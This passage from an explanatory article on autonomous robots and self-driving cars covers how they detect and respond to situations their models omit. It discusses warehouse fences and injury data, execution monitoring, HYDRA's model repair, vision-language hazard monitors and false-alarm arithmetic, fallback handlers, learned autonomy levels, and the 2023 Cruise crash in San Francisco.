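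Ocado rebuilt the Andover warehouse and again used robots on a grid. The BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire* gives the new building's capacity as 59,000 deliveries a week, compared with the 30,000 orders the old one had been processing.

### Gaps in the public figures

These fires became public because they were large. Warehouse operators publish very little about how often robots stop, collide or need rescuing, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate per robot or per hour. Even Stinson's thesis, which is unusually detailed, gives no undisguised count.

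Injury records are easier to find, but the figures below do not show how many injuries resulted from a gap in a robot's model. International Business Times UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) reports a study that found 77% more non-severe injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its other warehouses, and fewer severe ones. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) puts the reduction in severe injuries at 40% and links the extra minor injuries to repetitive movements. These figures include cases where no robot made a mistake, such as a worker straining a shoulder because shelves arrive faster. Amazon has published its own comparison of the two kinds of warehouse, but GeekWire pointed out that Amazon had not disclosed how many of each it included.

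### Taking the fence away

*The Proving Grounds*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, reports that a robot-only floor needs no heating or lighting and can hold up to 25% more stock, because shelves can stand closer together. The article also describes the problems that Bruce Welty, a warehouse owner, had while using Kiva's robots for four years. Thousands of floor stickers needed maintenance, grime stopped the robots, and their infrared sensors did not always prevent serious accidents. Welty had spent more than $10 million and had to arrange his whole warehouse around the system.

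Welty responded by founding Locus Robotics, whose robots share the aisles with workers. A rival, 6 River Systems, accepted that its own robot was less efficient than Kiva's system but estimated that it cost $60,000 per packing station, compared with $500,000 for Kiva's. Warehouse workers typically spend three-quarters of their time walking, and the 6 River robot cuts this by at least half. If nothing else changed, halving the walking would reduce the time per order to 62.5% of the original, so a worker could fill 1.6 times as many orders. Enright and Wurman put the gain from Kiva's system, which removes the walking entirely, at two to three times. These prices are several years old, but companies must still choose between paying to restructure the building and accepting a smaller gain in an ordinary one.

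Without a fence, the robot's software has to deal with people again. The laser scanner on 6 River's robot covers only about the first six inches above the floor. One of the company's founders explained that the robot might mistake a person's legs for a rack and cut the corner instead of slowing down and giving the person more room. The company added a 3D camera to tell the two apart. This is the same missing-class problem as in the kneeling worker example, and it didn't matter while a fence kept people out.

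Amazon uses both approaches. According to Amazon, its Hercules and Titan robots stay in areas that only authorised specialists may enter. Proteus moves carts of packages outside the fences. It navigates with its own map and sensors and stops when anything comes too close. Tucson Post's *Amazon reveals warehouse robot that responds to commands* (2026) describes a new version that takes conversational instructions. Amazon still employs floor monitors to keep Proteus's working area free of spills and stray objects.

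ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, distinguishes enclosed zones, which only authorised people may enter, from areas that people share with the trucks. In shared areas, a truck generally has to detect a person in its path and stop. The American standard R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots and has separate parts for the manufacturer and for the company that installs them, since a robot that is safe in one building may be dangerous in another with blind corners. A sensor that stops the robot for anything in its path doesn't need to identify the object, so it can protect people from some mistakes in the planner's model, but not if a load falls sideways or the robot is moving too fast to stop.

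### The boundary on a road

A self-driving car's operational design domain, which limits where and when it drives, serves the same purpose as a warehouse fence. A developer might limit a car to mapped streets in one city, with speed limits up to 45 mph and no snow. The developer then doesn't have to prepare the car for mountain passes or icy bridges and can focus testing on the remaining conditions.

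Being within the domain is like a planner's precondition for the whole trip, except that it has to stay true until the car arrives. A warehouse manager can usually ensure this by locking a gate. A car company can refuse a trip if it is snowing at the start, but it can't prevent snow from starting ten minutes later. Even a small risk matters for a large fleet. If a car had a one in 10,000 chance of leaving its domain in any given minute, about one 20-minute trip in 500 would be affected, or about 20 a day for a fleet that made 10,000 such trips daily.

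Some limits are easier to check than others. The car can compare its position with the edge of the mapped area, and the route planner can leave out the roads beyond it. Weather changes gradually and varies from street to street, so the developer has to define conditions such as "heavy rain" by thresholds that the car can check with its sensors. Roadworks can take the car outside its domain even within the mapped area, by moving the lanes away from where the map shows them. People can also direct the car outside its domain, as when a police officer waves it onto a closed road or the wrong side of the street. The car would then have to disobey the officer to stay within its limits.

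The boundary matters more at higher speeds. Warehouse robots travel at less than 5 mph, according to ASME's article. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so with equally strong brakes a car at 50 mph needs 100 times the distance of a robot at 5 mph. At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, that is about 36 metres compared with 36 centimetres, excluding reaction time. A car that stops in a live traffic lane can also become a hazard itself, while a stopped robot may hold up a corridor.

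A narrow domain also makes the service less useful. A car that can't drive in heavy rain is unavailable when many people would most like a ride, and a passenger who went out in dry weather may have no ride home. If the developer widens the domain to include rain, the car has to handle hidden lane markings, longer stopping distances and pedestrians who hurry across the road with their heads down. Each extension also adds more combinations of conditions to test.

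Staying inside the domain does not guarantee that the car's model is adequate. A car that encounters a mattress on a dry, mapped street at noon can still be within all its limits on roads, weather and speed. The Tempe crash also happened on a road that Uber's fleet had driven often. A car can check the limits its developers wrote down, but to detect other problems it needs evidence during the drive that its predictions are failing.

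## Detecting that the model no longer fits

A robot can gather evidence that its model no longer fits by comparing the model's predictions with its sensor readings while a plan runs, which researchers call execution monitoring. A difference may come from sensor noise, a fault the designers have already listed, or a gap in the model, and the robot has to decide which. *Intelligent Execution Monitoring in Dynamic Environments* (Fichtner, Großmann and Thielscher, 2003) describes an office delivery robot that monitors its actions this way and looks for an explanation before it tries to recover.

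### The shelf that stays on the floor

Suppose robot `r1` has docked under shelf `s7` and raised its lift. The model predicts `(carrying r1 s7)`, but the load sensor reads zero.

Noise is the easiest explanation to test, because the robot can read the sensor again. If the sensor wrongly reads zero 5% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of three false zeros in a row is one in 8,000. A broken sensor would also give three zeros, so the robot needs a second measurement, such as the current in the lift motor.

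A robot can use logic to reject some false position readings. *A Synthesis of Automated Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Efficient, Robust Decision-Making* (Leonetti, Iocchi and Stone, 2016) describes a robot that believes it is in the office when its positioning software suddenly places it in the lab. The robot accepts the new position, although it has not moved. If the software places it in both rooms at once, the robot rejects the reading because no state of its model allows that.

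If the reading is correct, the robot can check it against a list of known faults. Fichtner and colleagues gave their robot such a list for driving to an office: stalled motors, an obstacle, a closed door, a timeout or an interruption. A similar list for `pick` might link a high motor current to a stalled lift. But one symptom can have many causes. A robot that has stopped moving may have lost track of its position, met a person or hit a bump in the floor. Adding features to the model makes the cause easier to narrow down, but it also gives the robot more facts to keep up to date.

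If someone has bolted the shelf to the floor, the list may have no entry that fits. *Trustworthy Autonomy Without Human Intervention in Uncertain Domains* (Ho, 2026) distinguishes failure classification, which recognises failures the system has met before, from anomaly detection, which flags departures from normal data without examples of failure. Ho argues that a robot needs both. An anomaly detector could flag the bolted shelf, but it would not identify the cause or a remedy.

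In May 2005, the operators of NASA's Opportunity rover noticed that it was moving less than expected across a Martian dune. They could not fully observe the ground, but they inferred that the rover was stuck in loose soil and planned an escape. *DISCOVERHISTORY* (Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk, 2012) describes an algorithm that automates this kind of reasoning. The algorithm starts from a contradictory history, such as one in which a rover drove to a new location but is still at the old one. To remove the contradiction, it can add an event that nobody observed, remove an event that the model predicted, or change an assumption about a hidden fact in the initial state. It prefers the explanation with the fewest changes. In the rover example, it can conclude that the rover was in a pit from the beginning.

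Applied to the shelf, the algorithm might infer that the shelf slipped off, that the lift never engaged, or that the shelf was jammed all along. But it can use only the events and predicates already in the model. If the shelf is too heavy and the model has no predicate for weight, the algorithm will find either no explanation or a wrong one.

### What each check can miss

The load sensor tests an immediate effect of `pick`. The robot can also keep testing the conditions that later steps and the goal depend on, such as whether the picking station is still open. A broader check compares the whole scene, including things the plan doesn't use, with what the robot expects to see.

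| What happens | Immediate effects | Conditions needed later | Whole scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shelf stays on the floor | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| A supervisor closes the station while the robot is in the bay | Missed | Detected | Detected if the scene description includes closures |
| A carton falls in the aisle after the robot's last trip through it | Missed | Missed | Detected if a camera covers the aisle |
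| A bottle on the shelf drips along the route | Missed | Missed | Detected only if the scene description includes liquids |
| A robot hands a worker a hot part | Missed | Missed | Missed if no sensor registers heat or injury |

In the earlier spill and burn examples, everything the model predicts still happens, so a monitor limited to the model's predicates would miss the spill and the burn no matter how often it checked.

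*Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a robot can gain even with this limitation. Before each action, the system turns the action's PDDL preconditions into questions for a vision-language model, such as whether the cup is on the table. After the action, it does the same for the effects. It asks each question in five different wordings and takes the majority answer. If the answers disagree or the view is poor, the robot moves to a better viewpoint and asks again. In 100 household trials with a real robot, 72 of which included an unexpected situation, it completed 88% of the tasks, compared with 76% and 69% for two rival systems.

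In a separate simulation, the robot completed 66.5% of its tasks when it checked both preconditions and effects, 53.0% when it checked only effects and 41.5% when it checked only preconditions. Checking effects helped more partly because half of all attempts to grasp or cut something failed in this test, and a failed grasp can be detected only after the action. The questions come from the planner's own predicates, so none would be about a puddle unless a designer had included a predicate for puddles.

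Whole-scene checks compare more of the scene, so they can reveal objects that the planner ignores. *Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning for Failure-Resilient Embodied Agent* (2025) describes a robot that, before it acts, records the objects and their spatial relations as a graph and compares it with graphs from successful demonstrations. *Guardian* (2025) uses a vision-language model to check whether a subtask succeeded, based on a description of the task and images from before and after the subtask. These checks can also flag harmless differences, such as a new poster on the wall, so the designer has to decide how large a difference should count.

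### HYDRA's mismatch score

*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes HYDRA, an agent that decides whether its model still fits by calculating how far its observations differ from the model's predictions. It then searches for a change to the model that would explain the difference. HYDRA's models are written in PDDL+, an extension of PDDL that can represent both quantities, such as speed, and changes that the agent does not cause, such as a ball falling.

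After carrying out a plan, HYDRA simulates the same plan in its model. It then compares the expected states with the observed ones:

C = (1/n) × Σᵢ γⁱ × ‖observed stateᵢ − expected stateᵢ‖

Here n is the length of the trajectory, the double bars stand for the distance between two states, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Small errors tend to add up over time, so γ gives later differences less weight. If C is above a threshold the designer set for the domain, HYDRA starts searching for a repair.

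For example, suppose a warehouse robot's model sets its speed at 1 metre per second, but a wet floor has reduced its real speed to 0.8. At 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds, its position differs from the prediction by 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 metres. With γ = 0.9, the score is (0.18 + 0.324 + 0.437)/4, or about 0.235. The threshold is 0.05, and the designer allows changes to the modelled speed in steps of 0.1. One step down lowers the score to 0.118, and a second lowers it to zero, so the search stops at 0.8 metres per second. The agent now predicts the robot's movement correctly, although its model still does not represent the water on the floor.

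The full search tries combinations of changes to many variables and favours those that lower the score with few changes. A faster version, called focused repair, assumes that the mismatch has a single cause and changes only one variable at a time.

Mohan and colleagues tested HYDRA on three games, in which they introduced a lasting change without telling the agent:

| Game | Change | Basis of the score | Threshold | Result |
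|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole++, balancing a pole on a cart | Cart ten times as heavy | Position of the cart and angle of the pole | 0.009 | Performance fell to about 40%, then returned to about 100% in as few as six episodes |
| Science Birds, a version of Angry Birds | Stronger gravity | 50 for each pig whose survival the model predicted wrongly, plus the error in the bird's maximum height | 10 | Performance recovered by episode 28, after a change following episode 7 |
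| PogoStick, a crafting task in Minecraft | Trees yield two, three or five times as many logs | Mainly the number of objects | 2 | The agent updated its model after one episode, and its average score rose from about 10,000 to 15,000 |

In CartPole++, HYDRA typically repaired its model by increasing the cart's mass from 1 to about 10, a change that an engineer can read and check. Focused repair took 1.34 seconds on average, compared with 19 seconds for the full search. A neural network trained by trial and error did much worse with the heavier cart. Its performance fell to about 20% and took 300 episodes to reach about 40%. HYDRA sometimes made a wrong repair after a single episode but corrected it with more evidence.

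These results cover changes that suited the method. The designers had listed the cart's mass among the variables that HYDRA could adjust, and each trial had only one change, always between episodes. The search changes only numbers already in the model, so it could not have added a carton or a rule about fragile goods. Other researchers have built systems that can add such things.

HYDRA has two other monitors for changes that the mismatch score might miss. One flags objects that it cannot classify with enough confidence. In Science Birds it detected most new types of object, but it classified a new orange bird as an ordinary red one. The other monitor uses a neural network to predict how many points each shot should earn, and flags large errors. Mohan and colleagues measured this monitor's accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a shot in a changed game has a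 larger error than a shot in a normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. The monitor reached 0.91 when gravity stopped affecting the birds, but only 0.53 when a storm pushed them off course.

In *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*, Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues adapted HYDRA to simulated military missions in which several agents act at once and the timing of actions varies. The observed states no longer matched the expected ones step by step, and the team could not easily tell measurement error from a real change, so they compared only the final states. A warehouse fleet whose robots run late would have the same difficulty, and comparing only final states would reveal the problem too late to prevent damage along the way.

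### How SAIL-ON graded detection

Researchers need a common test to compare agents of this kind. The US defence research agency DARPA created one in its SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). According to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023), the programme dealt with novelty that violates an agent's stated or unstated assumptions about the world. The categories of novelty include new objects, actions, rules, goals and events. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) adds that the participants divided these into easy, medium and hard levels.

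The programme graded detection and adaptation separately. *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physical puzzles, uses the programme's detection measures: the percentage of trials in which the agent detects the change correctly, and the delay, which is the average number of changed tasks the agent needs before it reports the change. An agent that reports it during the first changed task has a delay of 1, the best possible. *NovPhy* measures adaptation by the area under a curve of the agent's pass rate after the change, so an agent that recovers sooner scores higher.

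*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports one agent's results at Monopoly. In each trial, the agent played 100 games against three standard opponents. At some point an independent evaluator changed the game, and the change lasted until the end of the trial. The agent won 76% of games without a change. Its detection rate ranged from 32% to 90% across nine categories of change, but a higher rate did not always go with better play. In one hard category it detected 48% of the changes but won only 29% of its games, while in another it detected 32% and won 82%. An agent can miss a change that hardly affects its play, or detect one and still have no good response.

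*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) uses a single score for detecting a novelty and responding to it in a simulated mission. An agent receives half a point if it detects the novelty but understands it only well enough to abort, and a full point if it goes on to complete the mission. Giving credit for a justified stop makes sense for robots too. But each of the Monopoly trials contained a change, so a high detection rate in them does not show how often a robot would stop unnecessarily. This matters in a warehouse, where a robot may handle thousands of ordinary situations before it meets a new one.

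### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model could identify the burning vehicle in Waymo's example, and might also detect other harms that the planner's model leaves out, such as spilled liquid or an injured person. Several groups have therefore tried asking vision-language models whether a scene looks abnormal.

Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, gave a model five frames from five seconds of driving video and asked for a one-word verdict, which took about half a second. On clips from a British hazard-perception practice test, the model detected 51 of 66 hazards (77.3%) but also raised 84 false alarms on 180 normal stretches of video, so 37.8% of its alarms were correct. The team had aimed to detect at least 90% of hazards, have at least 80% of alarms correct and get each answer within a second. On video, the model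 met only the speed target. Compressing it further made it slightly faster, but it then detected only seven of the 66 hazards.

A car should stop for a fire hose lying across its lane but ignore a stop sign printed on a billboard, though both are unusual. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a monitor that judges the car's behaviour instead of the scene. It predicts from the early part of a clip whether the car should continue, slow down, stop or wait, then compares this prediction with the car's estimated movement. On 235 AI-generated clips, it detected 77.3% of the wrong actions, with a false-alarm rate of 12.0%. A simpler monitor that judged the video in one step detected 53.6%, with a false-alarm rate of 7.2%.

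A variant of the monitor that used hand-marked decision times detected 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for the billboard. But it detected only 19 of 40 cases in which the car failed to react to a real hazard, which are usually more dangerous. This variant took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip. A car at 45 mph travels about 940 metres in that time, so the monitor is better suited to reviewing recordings than to stopping a car.

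Some driving models also describe in words what they are about to do, which gives a monitor another prediction to check. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) studied 150 such descriptions from Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5, each paired with a planned trajectory. A third of the descriptions were unreliable, mostly because they did not match the scene. The trajectory contradicted 26 of the 100 reliable descriptions. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74. A contradiction is a useful warning sign, but most contradictory plans were safe, and a trajectory that matches its description can still be unsafe. False alarms were also common when Yu and colleagues automated the check.

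Calibration can improve on a vision-language model's own answers about safety. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a method that computes a learned risk score from the model's internal representations and sets the alarm threshold using labelled examples similar to the current scene. In simulated scenarios new to the monitor, it flagged about 90% of unsafe trajectories with one model and 88% with another, compared with about 5% and 39% for the models' own answers. The learned score also reduced the false-alarm rate by 43.8 and 54.5 percentage points compared with the same method without it. The statistical guarantee behind such thresholds assumes that the test scenes resemble the calibration scenes, which is doubtful for a situation nobody foresaw.

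### When almost every alarm is false

Even an accurate monitor would raise mostly false alarms if unmodelled situations are rare. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unmodelled, and the monitor detects 99% of these but also raises an alarm on 1% of ordinary scenes. Out of a million scenes, 100 are unmodelled and 999,900 are ordinary. The monitor raises 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so just under 1% of its alarms are real.

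The next table applies the same calculation to published error rates. The ship monitor comes from *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), which reports a small test with artificially edited hazards. The tests used different kinds of scenes, so the last column shows the effect of rarity and is not a ranking of the systems.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms per true alarm at 1 in 10,000 |
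|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 99% | 1% | 101 |
| Ship monitor | 100% | About 4% | About 400 |
| Adejumo and colleagues | 77.3% | 12.0% | About 1,550 |
| Runwal and colleagues | 77.3% | 46.7% | About 6,000 |

The share of alarms that are false depends as much on how often unmodelled scenes occur as on the monitor. In the earlier fleet example, the estimated chance of meeting something new was 0.4%. At that rate, the monitor that detects 99% of unmodelled scenes and raises false alarms on 1% of modelled ones would raise only about 2.5 false alarms for each true one. As developers add more situations to the model, new ones become rarer, so a larger share of the alarms will be false unless the monitor improves.

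Frequent checking makes a false alarm more likely during a run. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines a monitor's false-alarm rate as the probability that its score exceeds the threshold at any point in a run that would have succeeded. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a run with 100 checks has a 63% chance of at least one. At the same rate per check, 1,000 robots that each checked one scene a minute would make about ten needless stops every minute. Such stops can block a corridor or cause a collision on a road. Uber's one-second braking delay was meant to limit the effects of false alarms.

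To reduce the ratio to one false alarm per true one, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000 while still detecting 99% of unmodelled scenes. Adding a second monitor with the same error rates as the first would achieve nearly the same result if their errors were independent. Out of a million scenes, both would raise an alarm on about 98 unmodelled scenes and 100 ordinary ones. But the errors may not be independent, because the same reflection may cause errors in two cameras. Runwal and colleagues suggest requiring several alarms in a row. This filters out momentary errors but not a reflection that lasts several seconds, and it delays the response to a real hazard.

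Stopping on every alarm can still be right if a needless stop does little harm and the harm to be prevented is severe. At 101 false alarms per true one, it is worthwhile only if a justified stop prevents more than 101 times the harm that a needless one causes. If a needless stop delays one warehouse robot by 30 seconds, a justified stop must prevent something worse than losing about 50 minutes of that robot's time. Preventing an injury to a worker easily justifies stopping on every alarm, but preventing a slightly crooked box does not. When a robot can slow down and take a second look before it stops, each false alarm causes less disruption, so the designer can use a more sensitive monitor.

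## Choosing an action when no model applies

After a monitor raises an alarm, the robot must still choose an action, even if that is to stand still. It normally chooses by predicting the result of each option, but the alarm means its predictions may be wrong. Designers therefore give robots fallback responses that need less knowledge than a full plan, though each still assumes something about the world. In the table, a warehouse robot has detected an object in the aisle that it cannot identify.

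| Response | What the robot does | What this assumes | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue cautiously | Edges forward at low speed | Slow contact does little harm | The object is a worker's hand |
| Gather information | Waits, or moves its camera | There is time to look, and a better view will settle the question | The object is leaking a gas that no sensor registers |
| Switch to an exception handler | Runs a procedure for blocked aisles | Designers foresaw this type of situation, and the robot has identified it correctly | The procedure reverses the robot into someone behind it |
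| Ask a person | Sends pictures and waits | Someone is free, the network works and the pictures show enough | Forty robots ask at the same time |
| Stop | Brakes and stays where it is | The place is safe to stand in, and nothing gets worse meanwhile | The robot is blocking a fire exit |

A car stuck behind seagulls can edge forward, but doing the same when someone is lying in the road would be very dangerous. A planner can weigh the value of another observation against the delay, and Ho describes a variant of the POMDP that rewards a robot for reducing its uncertainty as well as for finishing its task. But more observations only help the robot choose among the explanations its model contains.

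An exception handler is a separate decision procedure that takes over when the normal model's assumptions fail. Afterwards, the robot may or may not be able to resume its old plan. Parashar, Naik and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Modeling of Assembly Contingencies and Planning for Repair*, describe both outcomes for a two-armed assembly robot. If the robot has fastened a screw too early and blocked another part, it can remove the screw and resume its plan, provided it knows how to reverse the action. If nothing it could learn would let it return to the old plan, it needs a new plan that starts from the current situation. Simple failures were by far the most common on their robot, which suggests that a few handlers can deal with many of the failures in a controlled workplace.

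### A car that switches between procedures

The prototype car built by Svegliato and colleagues combines most of these responses. Its main procedure plans a route as if the road were clear. Three handlers deal with one type of obstacle each: static obstacles, which never move; dynamic ones, which stop and go, like a garbage truck; and erratic ones, such as an animal. A fourth handler hands control to the person in the driver's seat. A controller above them keeps a belief, a probability for each of four possibilities: no obstacle, or an obstacle of one of the three types.

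The controller runs the route planner for fixed periods and runs each handler until it finishes. Each procedure then returns a signal, such as whether an obstacle is moving or blocking the car, which the controller uses to update its belief. The controller can also wait or edge forward to learn more. The handlers differ mainly in the probability they assign to the obstacle clearing the way by itself. The static handler assigns a low probability and passes at once. The dynamic handler passes with caution, and the erratic handler waits.

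Suppose a vehicle is standing in the lane ahead, and the controller assigns a 60% probability that it is static, 30% that it is dynamic and 10% that it is erratic. The car waits a few seconds, during which its sensors would mistakenly report movement from a static obstacle 5% of the time, and would correctly report it from a dynamic one 60% of the time and from an erratic one 80% of the time. If they report movement, the three probabilities become 10%, 62% and 28%, so the dynamic handler becomes the best match. If they report none, the probabilities become 80%, 17% and 3%.

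The team simulated a route with 12 obstacles, three of each type and three that the car could not recognise. Without handlers, every obstacle would have led to a collision or an endless wait.

| Handlers available | Time the car drove itself | Handovers to the driver | Route time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human help only | 51.4% | 12 | 750.2 |
| Human help and static | 60.3% | 9 | 700.0 |
| Human help, static and dynamic | 72.0% | 6 | 649.8 |
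| Human help and all three | 84.3% | 3 | 599.5 |

These times can be divided into passing obstacles, handovers and the rest of the driving. Svegliato and colleagues report average times of 12.3 to 15.1 seconds for passing each type of obstacle, which add up to 163.8 seconds for all 12. The rest of the driving takes about 386 seconds. That leaves about 16.7 seconds per handover, or roughly 8 seconds to give the driver control and 8 to take it back. The figures fit only if the handlers passed obstacles about as quickly as the driver did, so all of the time they saved came from avoiding handovers.

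The 16.7 seconds counted for a handover also suggests a rule for when the car should ask for help. It should ask if the chance of choosing the wrong handler, multiplied by the harm of that mistake in equivalent seconds, exceeds 16.7. If a mistake is as bad as losing 100 seconds, the car should ask whenever it is more than about 17% likely to be wrong. It should therefore ask in the example above, where the vehicle ahead has not moved and is 80% likely to be static. If a mistake is as bad as losing 10,000 seconds, the limit drops to 0.17%, and the car needs far better evidence before it acts alone.

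The team also drove the prototype on a real road past a parked car, a slow-moving car and an unpredictable pedestrian. The drive showed that the switching works outside a simulator, but three obstacles are too few to estimate how often the controller would choose a bad action.

### What the robustness theorem covers

Svegliato and colleagues also prove that their vehicle is "robust". They use the word differently from Nguyen and colleagues, who meant a plan's probability of success. Here a handler is strong if it is guaranteed to resolve its type of exception from every state, and the vehicle is robust if every exception that may arise has a handler guaranteed to resolve it.

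The proof treats each obstacle as a shortest-path problem in which every step has a cost and the goal is to get past it. The car can always avoid a collision by stopping, then drive on once the obstacle no longer blocks it, so at least one policy reaches the goal. A policy that might never reach the goal would have an infinite expected cost, so the planner will not choose it.

This argument holds only if the obstacle eventually clears. If an obstacle in the model has a 1% chance of clearing at each step, the average wait is 100 steps, and the chance of waiting longer than 1,000 is about 0.004%. But the team defines a static obstacle as one that stays stopped permanently. If an abandoned truck blocks the lane and the lanes on both sides stay closed, stopping never leads to the goal, and an endless wait is a failure in the team's model.

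The proof also treats stopping as safe. The handler's model omits traffic approaching from behind and ambulances that need the lane, so stopping can be correct in the model but still cause an accident or delay a rescue.

Finally, the theorem covers only obstacles that the car can detect and identify. The controller's belief has no entry for "something else". The human handler is meant to deal with anything that lacks its own procedure, but the controller has to detect when that handler is needed. A burning car that blocks the lane and does not move would match a static obstacle on those two signals, so the static handler would drive past the flames. A better detector would reduce this risk, but the theorem does not address the detector's quality.

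### Learning when to ask

A fixed rule for requesting help soon becomes outdated. At first the car may need approval for every unusual manoeuvre, but after a hundred approvals of the same one, the requests mostly waste time. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, let a robot learn how much help it needs in each situation. Their system can choose among four levels of autonomy:

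| Level | What the person does | Feedback the robot can learn from |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Performs the action | None |
| Verified | Approves or rejects the action beforehand | Approval or rejection |
| Supervised | Watches and can intervene | An override, or no override |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | None |

The planner chooses an action and a level together, and counts the person's effort as part of the cost. At the verified level, the probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

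λ(approve) × T(s, a, s′) + λ(reject) × [s = s′]

Here T is the robot's own model of what the action does, and the λ terms are the robot's estimates, from experience, of the probability of each answer. The bracket equals one if s′ is the same as s and zero otherwise, because a rejected action leaves the robot where it was. At the supervised level, an override leads to whatever state the person steers the robot into.

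For example, suppose a car takes 12 seconds to pass a delivery van, and each request for approval adds 10. If the person approves 90% of requests and the car asks again after each rejection, the expected total is 12 + 10/0.9, or about 23 seconds. Under supervision, the person's attention counts as 4 seconds and an override as 40. If the person would override whatever they would have rejected, the expected total is 12 + 4 + 0.1 × 40 = 20 seconds, so supervision is better. With only 50% approval, asking first is better, with an expected total of 32 seconds compared with 36 under supervision.

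The planner would estimate just 12 seconds for unsupervised driving in either case. At that level it relies entirely on the robot's own model, so a hazard missing from the model adds nothing to the estimate. If this calculation alone decided the level, the robot would tend to choose full autonomy in the situations it understands least. A separate list of the levels allowed for each action in each state prevents this. The robot can propose a change to the list, but a person has to give permission before it tries a new level. Basich and colleagues call this gated exploration.

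They tested the system on robot delivery and autonomous driving in simulation, integrated it with a prototype vehicle, and report that it was effective in both domains. The robot is meant to settle on the highest level it can handle without people overriding it. But the lack of an override is good evidence only if the supervisor is paying attention. The operator in the Tempe crash was looking at her phone, so a system that treated her failure to intervene as approval would have overestimated its own ability.

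The answers can also reveal what a model lacks. A person might always approve passing a van by day and always refuse at night. If the model does not record daylight, approval will appear random to the robot. A later paper, *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2020), uses such feedback to find important missing state features and add them to the model. It reports that the expanded model predicted human involvement better and improved overall performance.

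### The Cruise crash

A driverless car needs a fallback it can carry out alone. When it cannot safely continue, it usually enters a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state. The term comes from J3016, a document in which the engineering society SAE defines levels of driving automation. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the risk in this state need not be minimal, despite the name.

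Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, programmed its cars to stop in several ways. If a car could still drive reasonably well after a malfunction, it pulled over at the side of the road. If it could drive less well, it slowed gradually while avoiding places such as intersections. If it could not drive at all, it stopped in its lane. After a collision, another part of the software chose between pulling over and staying put, taking into account what the car had hit, which side was hit and how severe the impact seemed.

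On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, and the Nissan driver fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her, ran over her and stopped. Then it began to pull over with her underneath. Times in the table are relative to the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
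| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when the car is about 6.5 metres from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the movement |
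| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers another fallback stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

Most of these details come from reports that Cruise commissioned. Cruise (2024) published an account by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, much of it blacked out. The legal scholar Smith (2024) noted that the law firm's clients included Cruise and GM, and that its account contains little about GM.

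Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact. It also calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided that impact by braking at the moment the woman landed in the lane. As for the car's second movement, Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

Two errors led to that movement. The software had lost track of the woman's exact position and mistook a frontal collision for one on the side, so it chose to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover should end, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not recognise the spot as a place to stop. Correcting either error would probably have kept the car still.

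The software classified impacts as front, rear, left or right, with no category for a person under the car. A correct report of a frontal impact should still have been enough to prevent the dragging, so the missing category can't be the only cause. A neural network predicted how people and vehicles would move, and Exponent identified no hardware or software malfunction. Pulling over would have been a reasonable response to the collision the software registered, but it was disastrous because a different kind of collision had occurred.

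The car's left-side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. The car stopped because a check on its wheels recorded that one was not turning in step with the others. The check did not require information about the cause. Without it, according to Quinn Emanuel's report, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

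Contractors in Arizona had video and sound from the car within five seconds of the impact, but the car had paused for only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote assistance after any detected collision. He suspects that public anger about stranded robotaxis encouraged designs that clear the road as fast as possible. He also found no sign that the remote staff called the emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the crash, and the rescuers later used the car's communication link to ask the staff to keep it still.

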